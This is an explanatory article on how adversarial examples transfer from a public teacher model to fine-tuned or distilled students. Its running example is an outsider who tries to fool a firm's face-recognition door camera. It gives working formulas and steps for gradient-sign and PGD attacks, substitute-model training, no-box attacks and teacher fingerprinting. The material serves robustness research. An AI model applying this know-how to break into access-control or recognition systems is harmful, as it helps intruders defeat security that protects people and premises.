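# Adversarial examples that transfer from a teacher model to a student trained on data the attacker never sees

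## Adversarial examples, teachers and students

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most research deals with image classifiers, which are neural networks that take in a picture's pixel values and return a score for each class on a fixed list. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of a panda photograph by no more than the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Google's image classifier GoogLeNet then classified the panda as a gibbon. The US standards agency NIST (2025) groups such attacks under the name "evasion", in which the attacker alters the inputs to a model in use but not the model itself.

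An adversarial example made for one model often fools another as well. Researchers call this transfer, and it is particularly interesting when the two models are related. Few organisations train a large network from scratch. Many download a public model, the teacher, and derive their own model, the student, from it. An attacker can download the teacher too, but the organisation can keep the student's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and training data private. The question is how much of the teacher's vulnerability the student inherits, and how.

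The example throughout is a small firm that wants its entrance camera to recognise 65 employees. It has ten photographs of each, far too few to train a face recogniser from scratch, so it adapts a public one. The figures match an experiment in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (2018) by Wang, Yao and colleagues, which used celebrities rather than employees. An outsider who wants to get in by posing as an employee has a copy of the public model but has never seen the firm's photographs.

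### Finding the worst small change

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights, written θ, until a loss is small. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model does on an input x whose correct class is y. (The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y.) An attacker keeps the weights fixed and works on the input instead, looking for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this as a constrained maximisation:

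max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The attack is only meaningful with such a limit. Mądry and colleagues point out that if pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

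The bars in ‖δ‖ stand for a norm, a measure of the size of δ, and two norms are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel a little. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 budget lets the attacker spread the change thinly or concentrate it on a few pixels. On a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1, changing all 784 values by 0.3 gives an L∞ size of 0.3 and an L2 size of 8.4, whereas changing one pixel from black to white gives 1 under both norms. A value of ε therefore means little without its norm and pixel scale. An ε of 8 is small when pixel values run from 0 to 255, because it is about 3% of the range. Neither norm matches human perception very well, and Wang and colleagues set the budget for their attacks with a structural similarity score instead.

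Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes can have a large effect by starting with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Moving every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by εmn, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. The budget limits ε, but the shift also grows with n, and a colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 values. Random noise of the same size shifts the total far less because its contributions mostly cancel. One linear classifier for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under attack with an L∞ budget of 0.25. Deep networks are not linear, but on this account they behave enough like linear models for the same method to work.

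That account leads directly to the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker runs the picture through the model, computes the loss for the correct class, and backpropagates to get the gradient ∇ₓL. The gradient has one entry per pixel value, positive where a higher value would raise the loss and negative where it would lower it. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves each pixel value by the full ε in that direction. For an L2 budget, the attacker instead rescales the gradient to length ε and uses that as the step. The attack is fast because it needs only one gradient, but it is crude. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the attack was designed for speed and does not look for the smallest perturbation that would work. The gradient describes the loss only close to x, and it may point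 in a different direction by the end of a full step of ε.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, gets round this with many short steps. (In spite of the name, the attacker climbs the loss.) Under an L∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
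4. Wherever a pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, set it back to the edge of the allowed range. This is the projection, written Π.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

As a formula, steps 2 to 4 are

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

For handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of ε = 0.3 and forty steps of 0.01. For CIFAR10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, they used ε = 8 and seven steps of 2. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so the attack can reach the edge of the allowed range and keep searching along it. One CIFAR10 network, which they had trained to withstand attack, correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% after a single gradient-sign step, and 45.8% after twenty steps of PGD within the same budget. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images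 and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better.

All of this is untargeted, in that any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong answer t beforehand and lowers the loss for t, which flips the sign in the formula:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

A dismissed employee whom the camera should flag needs only an untargeted attack, since being mistaken for anyone else is enough, while an intruder who wants to pass for the finance director needs a targeted one. Both attacks require gradients, and the attacker needs the model's weights to compute them. The outsider has only the public model's weights, so he has to craft the perturbation on that model. A model used to craft adversarial examples meant for another model is called a surrogate.

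### Counting what transfers

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples crafted on one model that also fool another, but papers differ on the denominator. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define the rate as Q/P, where P is the number of examples that fooled the source model and Q is the number of those that also fool the target. The denominator can instead include every example the attacker produced, even those that failed to fool the source. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, reported both kinds of rate for two copies of Google's Inception v3 network, A and B, which differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. For each rate, they used copy A to alter 1,000 images, with an L∞ budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale.

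| Attack crafted on A | Error of A, all altered pictures | Error of B, only pictures that fooled A | Error of B, all altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| Many steps, untargeted | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 100% | 13% | 32% |

In the top row, the filter raises the figure. It removes pictures on which the attack failed against A, and those were presumably less likely to fool B too. In the bottom row, the attack almost never failed against A, yet the filtered figure is less than half the unfiltered one. The likely reason is that the filter also required A to have classified the clean picture correctly. Networks of this type classify about 78% of clean pictures correctly, so B gets roughly a fifth of them wrong without any attack, and the unfiltered figure counts those errors as successful attacks.

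*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues for the conditional figure for similar reasons. A joint count, the share of all examples tried that fool both models, also depends on the accuracy of the two models and the strength of the attack on the source, so it can't be compared fairly between settings. The unfiltered error is still useful for estimating how many mistakes to expect from an attacker who alters every available picture. An outsider attacking the firm's model probably wouldn't do that, because they can test each picture on the public model first.

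Targeted attacks need a separate measure of transfer. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) distinguishes the untargeted transfer rate, which counts any error by the second model, from the targeted rate, which counts only cases where the second model gives the class the attacker chose. The 13% in the table is the untargeted rate for a targeted attack, so the targeted rate can be no higher.

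The public model that the firm uses as its teacher sorts faces into 2,622 people, none of whom works there. The teacher therefore has no correct label for an employee's face, so an attack can't fool it in the usual sense of turning a correct answer into a wrong one. Wang and colleagues aimed their perturbations at the teacher's internal layers and measured success only on the student.

### Three ways to make a student

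The firm's most obvious option is to copy the teacher's weights. In the procedure that Wang and colleagues describe, the student starts with copies of the first N − 1 of the teacher's N layers. The firm replaces the last layer, which scored the teacher's 2,622 people, with a new one that has 65 outputs. It then trains the student on its own photographs with the first K layers frozen, meaning that their weights don't change. K can range from N − 1, where only the new layer is trained, to 0, where every layer is. Fine-tuning, in the broad sense of starting from the teacher's weights and training further on new data, covers this whole range, though some authors use the word only for K = 0. Freezing more layers requires less data and suits a student whose task is close to the teacher's.

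A student needs far less training data than its teacher. VGG-Face, the sixteen-layer teacher in the experiment, was trained on 2.6 million photographs. A student built on it reached 93.47% accuracy with ten photographs per person, while the same architecture did little better than guessing when it started from random weights. With ninety photographs per person, and only the new layer trained, accuracy was 98.55%. The student keeps the teacher's computation, unchanged in the frozen layers and modified in the rest. The staff photographs, the new layer and whatever the firm's training changed remain private, but an attacker who has the teacher has an exact copy of every frozen layer.

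Suppose instead that the camera's chip has no room for sixteen layers. The firm can train a smaller network to reproduce the public model's outputs, a procedure that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, call distillation. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, zᵢ for each class, and then turns the logits into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

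The temperature T is normally 1, and raising it flattens the probabilities. Logits of 10, 5 and 0 give 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005% at T = 1, but 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 5. The point of flattening is that the teacher's wrong answers contain information. An image of a BMW has a very small chance of passing for a garbage truck, Hinton and colleagues observe, but a far smaller one of passing for a carrot, and at T = 1 such differences are too slight to affect training. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, both at temperature T, one can write the loss as

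L = (1 − w) · T² · KL(p ‖ q) + w · H(y, q at T = 1)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero when they agree. H is the cross-entropy with the correct label y, and w is a weight, which works best when small. The factor T² compensates for gradients that shrink as 1/T². Hinton and colleagues wrote the first term as a cross-entropy, while *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) uses the divergence. The two differ by an amount that depends only on the teacher, so the choice doesn't affect the student's training.

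On a test set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, so the teacher's outputs for other digits must have contained much information about what a 3 looks like.

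In the firm's version, the public model describes each employee by how closely their photographs resemble 2,622 strangers. The small network learns to reproduce these descriptions, and the firm adds a layer that maps them to 65 names. The label term drops out of the loss because no employee is among the teacher's classes. The student learns from the teacher's outputs on the photographs, so it doesn't need the teacher's weights and can have a different architecture. The photographs stay private here too, since the firm can run the public model on its own machines.

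A student can also be trained without the firm's photographs. If a contractor builds the small network, the firm may refuse to hand over pictures of its staff. The contractor can then feed the public model landscapes or random noise and train the student on the model's outputs. In the literature, the confidential data are usually the teacher's. *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2020), for example, cites Facebook's DeepFace, which was trained on 4 million confidential face images. That study tried noise, synthetic images and unrelated photographs as inputs, and concluded that they should be spread evenly over the teacher's classes for the student to learn well. *Learning from a Teacher using Unlabeled Data* (2019) likewise found that a teacher could pass on its knowledge through unlabelled images from a different distribution. The student learns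 how the teacher divides up inputs, but from examples unrelated to the task. The contractor therefore needs neither the teacher's training data nor the firm's photographs, and an attacker who stole the contractor's training set would find only landscapes or noise.

In subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait of its teacher from outputs that, unlike those in the cases above, have no evident relation to the trait. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated an experiment that Cloud and colleagues devised in 2025. They gave a small digit classifier thirteen outputs, ten for the digits and three with no assigned meaning, and trained the teacher on digits using only the ten. They then trained the student to match only the three meaningless outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. The student classified real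 digits with an average accuracy of 55% over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing, although single runs ranged from 26% to 76%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives the original result as over 50%. The teacher and student started from the same random weights, and the theory behind the effect assumes that their starting weights are the same or very close.

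## What the attacker knows and does not know

However the firm makes its student, the attacker can examine the teacher's internals but has to fool a model he has never seen. Security researchers describe what an attacker wants, knows and can do with a threat model. These details matter because researchers use "black-box attack" for attackers who know very different amounts, and a success rate measured for one may not hold for another.

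### Goal, capability and knowledge

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) begins with the attacker's goal. An attacker may want to disable a system for its legitimate users (an availability violation) or to get past it while it keeps working normally for everyone else (an integrity violation). The outsider wants an integrity violation. He needs the camera to give one wrong answer about his own picture while it keeps recognising everyone else, which suits him.

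The attacker can change only the pictures that the finished model receives. He can't add anything to the firm's training set, which would be a poisoning attack. Demontis and colleagues write Φ(x) for the set of altered versions of an input x that an attacker may use. Here Φ(x) contains every picture that is within the perturbation budget ε and has valid pixel values. In the experiments, the attacker sets pixel values directly, whereas at a real entrance the perturbation would also have to survive the lighting and the camera's optics.

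The attacker's knowledge is a tuple with four parts:

κ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data and X the set of features that the model takes as input, which for images means the pixels. The learning algorithm, including the objective it minimises, is f, and the learned parameters are w. A white-box attacker knows all four. The black-box attacker in this scheme knows only X and can't query the target. He gathers a dataset of his own, ideally from the same distribution as D, and trains a surrogate on it. His knowledge is then

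κ̂ = (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ)

with a hat on each part that he has had to replace. The outsider doesn't need to train a surrogate because he can download one. In place of f̂ and ŵ he has the teacher's architecture and weights, and his D̂ may be empty. If the firm froze some of the layers it copied, he also has the true values of part of w.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, define the attackers more formally. They write training as a randomised procedure,

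h ← train(H, X_train, Y_train, r)

where h is the finished model, H its architecture, X_train and Y_train the training inputs and their labels, and r the randomness, such as the random starting weights. A white-box attacker gets everything on both sides of the arrow. A non-interactive black-box attacker gets the training procedure and the architecture and can draw new examples from the distribution behind the training data, but gets neither h nor r. An interactive black-box attacker can also submit any input to the target and see which class it predicts. Both kinds of black-box attacker know the training procedure, so a defence has to work even against someone who knows that the target uses it.

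Unlike the non-interactive attacker, the outsider can't draw from the distribution of the firm's photographs. But he may know more about where the student's training started. Tramèr and colleagues stress that a black-box attacker never learns r, the randomness used in training. When a student starts from public weights, however, anyone can download most of its starting point. Only the new layer's starting weights and the order of the photographs remain random.

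To measure success, Tramèr and colleagues take the target's error rate over m altered inputs:

(1/m) · Σᵢ 1[argmax h(xᵢ′) ≠ yᵢ]

The term in the sum is 1 when the target gets the altered input xᵢ′ wrong and 0 otherwise. This rate is unfiltered, so it also counts errors the target would make without the alteration. The attacker can't test a picture on the student beforehand, so he cares most about the chance that a single picture works the first time.

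### Four kinds of access

Transfer attacks don't need queries to the target. In the threat model of *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker has full access to one or more surrogate models but cannot query the target while crafting the examples. A surrogate may be unrelated to the target. The unseen-data setting is the special case in which the surrogate is the target's teacher.

| The attacker has | White-box | Query-based black-box | No-box | Unseen-data setting |
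|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's weights | Yes | No | No | No, except for layers copied unchanged from the teacher |
| Queries to the target | Unlimited, on a private copy | Yes, often with a limit | None | None by default |
| Target's training data | Usually | Varies | No, at most a few related examples | No |
| Target's architecture | Yes | Varies | No | Often, if the student copies the teacher's |
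| Teacher's weights | Not needed | Not assumed | No | Yes |

Each column covers a range of cases. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found that query-based attackers learn different amounts from each query. The target may return only a label, the scores of the few most likely classes, or the scores of all classes. Their example of an attacker with no queries is a malware author who can't run the victim's detector. Wang and colleagues, whose attack on copied weights comes later, allow their attacker very few queries, for example one.

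### Queries in place of data

An attacker without training data can have the target label some. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who sees only the predicted label and knows neither the target's architecture nor its training data. Their method trains a surrogate, which they call a substitute, as follows:

1. Collect a small seed set of inputs of the right general kind, such as ten images of each digit.
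2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Send every input in the set to the target and record the label it returns.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on these labelled inputs.
5. Create a new input from each existing one, add the new inputs to the set, and return to step 3.

Step 5 uses the formula

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_c(x))

where F_c is the substitute's score for class c, the label that the target gave to x, and λ is the step size. The gradient indicates how the substitute's output varies around x, and the attacker spends the next queries along those directions. Papernot and colleagues also tried querying the target with random Gaussian noise, but the substitutes learned nothing useful from it. The aim is to copy the target's decision boundaries, the borders between its classes, with as few queries as possible. Once the substitute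 is ready, the attacker crafts adversarial examples on it with a white-box method and uses them on the target.

The target was a digit classifier that the company MetaMind trained automatically and hosted online. Its accuracy was 94.97%. One seed set was 150 images from the test set of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The other was 100 digits that the researchers wrote themselves on a laptop trackpad. They altered 10,000 test images with a single gradient-sign step on each substitute, under an L∞ budget of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale. MetaMind's classifier got 84.24% of these images wrong with the substitute that started from MNIST images and 78.72% with the one that started from trackpad digits. Both rates include images the classifier would have gotten wrong unaltered, but these account for only about five percentage points.

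The substitutes were poor classifiers, with accuracies of 81.20% and 67.00%. In a similar experiment on traffic signs, examples from a substitute with an accuracy of 60.12% transferred at least as well as those from one with 71.42%. A substitute therefore doesn't have to be good at the target's task. The choice of architecture mattered more than the "limited impact" the researchers describe. In a test of nine substitute architectures with a budget of 0.4, transfer rates ranged from 43% to 76%, and the highest came from the substitute with the same architecture as the target.

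This method needs many queries because the set of inputs doubles in every round, so 100 trackpad digits grow to 6,400 inputs after six rounds. Papernot and colleagues extended only a random selection of the inputs in later rounds, which makes the number of queries grow steadily instead of doubling. Even so, an outsider who had to stand in front of the entrance camera for each query would soon attract attention. The method also reverses the roles in the firm's case, because the target is the teacher that labels the data and the attacker's surrogate is the student that learns from the labels. In the unseen-data setting the attacker skips this work, because a model related to the target already exists and is free to download.

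### Attacks with twenty pictures or none

*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) removed the queries as well. The attacker has no access to the target and no model trained on a large dataset, only a handful of images from the same domain. For each image they want to alter, the attacker trains a separate surrogate on at most twenty images from two classes, including the image itself.

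An ordinary classifier memorises so few images and learns little that applies to others. Li and colleagues used an auto-encoder instead, a network in which an encoder compresses an image and a decoder builds an image from the result. They tried three ways of training it. In one, the network receives a rotated picture and has to return it upright. In another, it has to put four shuffled tiles back in order. The best method, prototypical reconstruction, also uses the class labels. The attacker picks one image from each class as its prototype, and the network learns to turn every image into the prototype of its class by minimising

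(1/n) · Σᵢ ‖Dec(Enc(xᵢ)) − p(yᵢ)‖²

where n is the number of images, Enc and Dec are the encoder and decoder, and p(yᵢ) is the prototype for the class of xᵢ. To do this well, the network has to tell the classes apart. The attacker then perturbs a picture so that the output moves away from the right prototype and towards the wrong one. A further stage enlarges the effect of the perturbation on the encoder's output, to improve transfer.

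The targets were eight classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, Li and colleagues reduced their average accuracy to 31.26%. An ordinary classifier trained on the same few images was a much weaker surrogate, leaving accuracy at 81.29%. Surprisingly, a surrogate trained on the same 1.2 million images as the targets did slightly worse than the auto-encoder, leaving accuracy at 36.26%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the attack on this surrogate lacked the extra stage. The budget is also large, at about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is three times what Mądry and colleagues allowed for CIFAR10.

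The method also worked on faces. Li and colleagues attacked Clarifai's commercial celebrity recogniser, training each surrogate on ten images of two people. The recogniser's accuracy fell from 100% to 15.40% with a perturbation budget of 0.1 and to 33.67% with 0.08. Using a face model trained on millions of images as the surrogate lowered accuracy to 14.29% and 21.85%, respectively. The large model's advantage was about one percentage point at the larger budget and twelve at the smaller one, so comparing surrogates only at a large budget can greatly understate the benefit of a better one.

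The attack in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does not need even the small training set. It transforms the image directly, without a surrogate model, and had an average success rate of 98.13% against ten ImageNet models. If some perturbations fool most models, one that fools both a teacher and its student may not depend on their relationship. To show that a student inherited a weakness, an experimenter has to run the same attack on an independent model trained for the same task without the teacher, and compare the results.

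### Four degrees of ignorance

"The attacker has not seen the training data" can describe four situations, which leave the outsider with progressively less:

- He lacks the firm's photographs but has others of the same employees, taken by the same camera. The sample is unknown, but the distribution is known.
- He has pictures of the same employees from social media, with different lighting, poses and quality. The distribution is unknown.
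- He knows that the model recognises faces but not whose. The labels are unknown.
- He knows only that the firm built some image classifier on a public model. The task is unknown.

Many published tests don't meet even the mildest of these conditions. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that the black-box attackers in their experiments are stronger than their own definition allows, because they train on exactly the same data as the target. Kurakin and colleagues also compared two Inception networks trained on the same images. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), Alecci, Conti and colleagues observe that earlier work mostly gives attacker and victim the same dataset, which they call unrealistic. Suya and colleagues found that most transfer attacks assume the attacker has data from the target's own distribution. They found no attack that used plentiful data from a different or only partly overlapping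 distribution, although they consider that the most realistic case, since anyone can collect roughly similar pictures from the internet.

Alecci and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer when the surrogate and target are trained on data from different distributions. For each of three two-way tasks (bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women), they collected one set of 10,000 images through Google and another through Bing. They trained 72 models on these sets, using three architectures and four class ratios, and attacked each model with examples crafted on every other model for the same task. The attacks were much weaker when the surrogate and target had different architectures, and in some cases almost useless. The source of the images mattered less. When the classes were strongly imbalanced, attacks from Bing models on Google models did about as well as the reverse for cats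 and dogs, but the results partly diverged for men and women.

Part of the apparent effect of architecture may come from a shared teacher. Alecci and colleagues describe their three architectures as models for fine-tuning, so two models with the same architecture may have started from the same public weights. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because it includes no pair of models with the same architecture that are known to have started from different weights.

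The ratio between the classes also mattered. When the target had trained on four times as many images of one class as of the other, attackers could easily make it mistake the rare class for the common one, but the reverse was extremely hard. An outsider who doesn't know how many photographs the firm has of each employee therefore can't tell which employee would be easiest to imitate. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies a simplified version of the same scheme to detectors of faked video and images, on the grounds that real attackers rarely have the defender's data distribution.

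Not knowing the student's labels is a problem for an ordinary attack, which pushes a picture across a boundary between two of the surrogate's classes. The target may have no such boundary. Wang and colleagues built students for four tasks, each with classes that its teacher lacked, and tried a strong white-box attack of this kind on the teachers. For all four tasks, fewer than 0.3% of the resulting examples fooled the student, which they attribute to the student's new classification layer. An attack on the teacher's internal layers may still succeed.

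Little research deals with attackers who don't know the target model's task. Alecci and colleagues cite work in which perturbations computed on paintings, cartoons or medical images fooled classifiers of everyday photographs. The attacker's data in that work came from another task, which is different from not knowing the target's task. An attacker may also face an unknown task with language models, if they know which pretrained model a company used but not what the company fine-tuned it to do.

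Suya and colleagues offer a way to place the teacher on this scale. They classify an attacker who downloads a pretrained model by how closely that model's training data match the target's, because the model reflects its training data even if the attacker holds none. Under this scheme, an outsider with a face recogniser knows more about the firm's model than one with a classifier of everyday objects, even if neither has a photograph of an employee.

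### Finding out which teacher the firm used

All of this assumes that the attacker knows which public model the firm started from, though he may be able to guess. In 2018, Wang and colleagues found that machine-learning services offered only a few teachers and recommended a default in their tutorials. Google's tutorial used one version of its Inception v3 network, and the PyTorch library hosted six image classifiers as teachers. An attacker who can't narrow the choice to one can craft examples on several candidates at once, but the perturbation then has to work on all of them within the same size limit.

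A few queries can replace the guess. The test that Wang and colleagues devised applies to students in which only the last layer is new. Such a student computes

S(x) = W · T(x) + B

where T(x) is the output of the copied layers, and W and B are the weights and biases of the new layer. For each candidate teacher, the attacker searches for a picture that makes T(x) zero. If the student comes from that teacher, only B remains, and its values are nearly equal across the classes. With the wrong teacher, T(x) isn't zero and a few classes dominate. Wang and colleagues measured this unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth and which is 0 when all values are equal.

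The method matched all seven students in the test to the right teachers. The coefficient was at most 0.058 for the true teacher and at least 0.443 for the others. The method even distinguished two releases of Inception v3 with the same architecture and different weights. It failed on students whose training had changed more than the last layer, where the coefficient never fell below 0.839. From such a failure, the attacker can infer that the teacher isn't among the candidates or that the student has changed too much for the easiest attack.

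This test needs the student's scores for all classes, and a door camera may show only a name. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to identify the teacher from the name alone. For each candidate teacher, the attacker takes an ordinary photograph and constructs a second picture that looks different but produces nearly the same values inside the teacher. A student built on that teacher usually gives both pictures the same label. The attacker submits many such pairs and picks the candidate with the most matches, or none if that candidate has too few.

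With seven candidates and 100 pairs for each, Chen and colleagues identified the teacher of all 126 students. They got the same result with 50 pairs per candidate, which still comes to 700 queries. The method works better when the student has many classes, because two unrelated pictures are then less likely to get the same label by chance. The firm's 65 names would therefore help the attacker.

| Students tested by Chen and colleagues | Correct answers |
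|---|---|
| Teacher among the candidates, all its convolutional layers copied and frozen | 126 of 126 |
| Same, without the last block of layers | 126 of 126 |
| Same, without the last two blocks | 83 of 126 |
| Teacher not among the candidates | 13 of 18 |
| No teacher, trained from scratch | 31 of 36 |

In the last two rows the correct answer was "none of these", and the method wrongly named a teacher for ten of the 54 students. An attacker who trusted such an answer would craft his examples on an unrelated model. Accuracy also tended to fall as training changed more of the copied layers. The drop in confidence was largest for networks with batch normalisation layers, which rescale values using averages from the training data. Chen and colleagues suggest that new data shift these averages and so change the features the student inherited.

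Testers can also trace the origins of language models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the observation that a fine-tuned model's outputs often remain close to its parent's. Using only queries, the test found 80–90% of all parent-child pairs, and 90–95% of the pairs it flagged were correct. *Stemma* (2026) assumes almost exactly the outsider's position, in which the tester can read the source model's scores but gets only text from the suspect. It also assumes that the suspect's operator doesn't detect or alter the test queries, which a firm that wanted to hide its teacher might do.

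A student trained only on a teacher's outputs has no copied layers to test, but its writing can reveal which teacher it learned from. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, found that shared words and phrases were an unreliable guide. Patterns in the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech were more useful, because students tended to reproduce the patterns common in their teachers' writing. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that its method picked the right teacher out of ten for all seven real distilled models it examined, but that teacher was DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, every time. When the testers could see only R1's final answers and not its reasoning, accuracy fell to zero. This would protect students of closed models that hide their reasoning, but an attacker who has downloaded the teacher can generate as much of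 its reasoning as he needs.

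## What was known about transfer between separately trained models

An attacker who has identified the teacher can craft adversarial examples on it. Some of them would fool the firm's model even if the firm had never used that teacher, so the baseline for measuring inheritance is the transfer rate between unrelated models. Since 2013, researchers have measured rates from below 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the size of the perturbation, the attack and the pair of models.

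### The first experiments

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also tested whether a network's vulnerability to these examples came from the particular images it was trained on. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained three small networks, A1 and B1 on the first half and A2 on the second. A1 and A2 had the same architecture, while B1 had larger layers.

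For each test image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that made one network misclassify it, then tested the perturbed image on the other two. They measured perturbation size as the root mean square change per pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so 0.06 corresponds to an L2 size of about 1.7. In a second round, they enlarged each perturbation to 0.1 without changing its direction.

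| Perturbation crafted on | Size | Error of A1 | Error of B1 | Error of A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B1 | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| A2 | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| A1, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B1, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| A2, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

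The networks got about 2% of clean test images wrong even without an attack, so the error rates at the smallest perturbation size show little transfer between networks trained on different halves of the data. At size 0.1, between 22% and 50% of the adversarial examples transferred, while noise of the same size had almost no effect. The weakness therefore doesn't come only from a particular set of training images. But transfer was much higher between networks trained on the same images. Adversarial examples made for A1 fooled B1 at least 96% of the time, and vice versa, even though their architectures differed.

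Larger perturbations tend to transfer better. A search for the smallest perturbation stops as soon as the image crosses the source network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary is rarely in exactly the same place, so the image may not cross it. An attacker who can't test the image on the target should therefore use the largest perturbation allowed.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the test to other types of model. They split the MNIST training data into five separate sets of 10,000 images and trained five types of model on each: neural networks, logistic regression (a linear classifier), support vector machines (which place the boundary as far as possible from the training examples), decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. They adjusted the attacks until the source model got almost every altered image wrong.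 With an L∞ budget of 0.3 for the gradient-sign attack, at least 49% of the examples crafted on one neural network fooled another trained on different images. Between logistic regression models, the rate was above 94%. Transfer rates were lower between two support vector machines, two decision trees or two nearest-neighbour classifiers.

The test of transfer between model types used one model of each type, trained on the full training set of 50,000 images. Examples crafted on logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91.43% of the time and the decision tree 87.42%. The neural network was the hardest to fool, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27%, depending on the source model. Part of that range is due to perturbation size. The attack on the decision tree changed images by about 1% on average, while most of the other attacks changed them by 11.5%, which puts the tree at a disadvantage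 as a surrogate in this comparison. A vote among all five types didn't help much, since examples from logistic regression still fooled it 44.14% of the time.

Handwritten digits are an easy task, and it was unclear whether large networks would behave the same way. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) downloaded five ImageNet classifiers: three sizes of ResNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They chose 100 images that all five classified correctly, altered them until one network misclassified every image, and tested the altered images on the other four. Depending on the pair of networks, between 61% and 95% of these untargeted examples transferred, with the lowest rate from GoogLeNet to the largest ResNet and the highest from VGG-16 to GoogLeNet. Examples did not clearly transfer better between networks of the same family. Those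 from VGG-16 fooled the smallest ResNet slightly more often than those from the two larger ResNets did.

These perturbations were large, with a root mean square (RMS) size of about 23 on the 0 to 255 scale. Later studies generally use an L∞ budget of 16, which limits the RMS size to at most 16. When Liu and colleagues kept the RMS size below 2, the examples still fooled the source network but transferred poorly.

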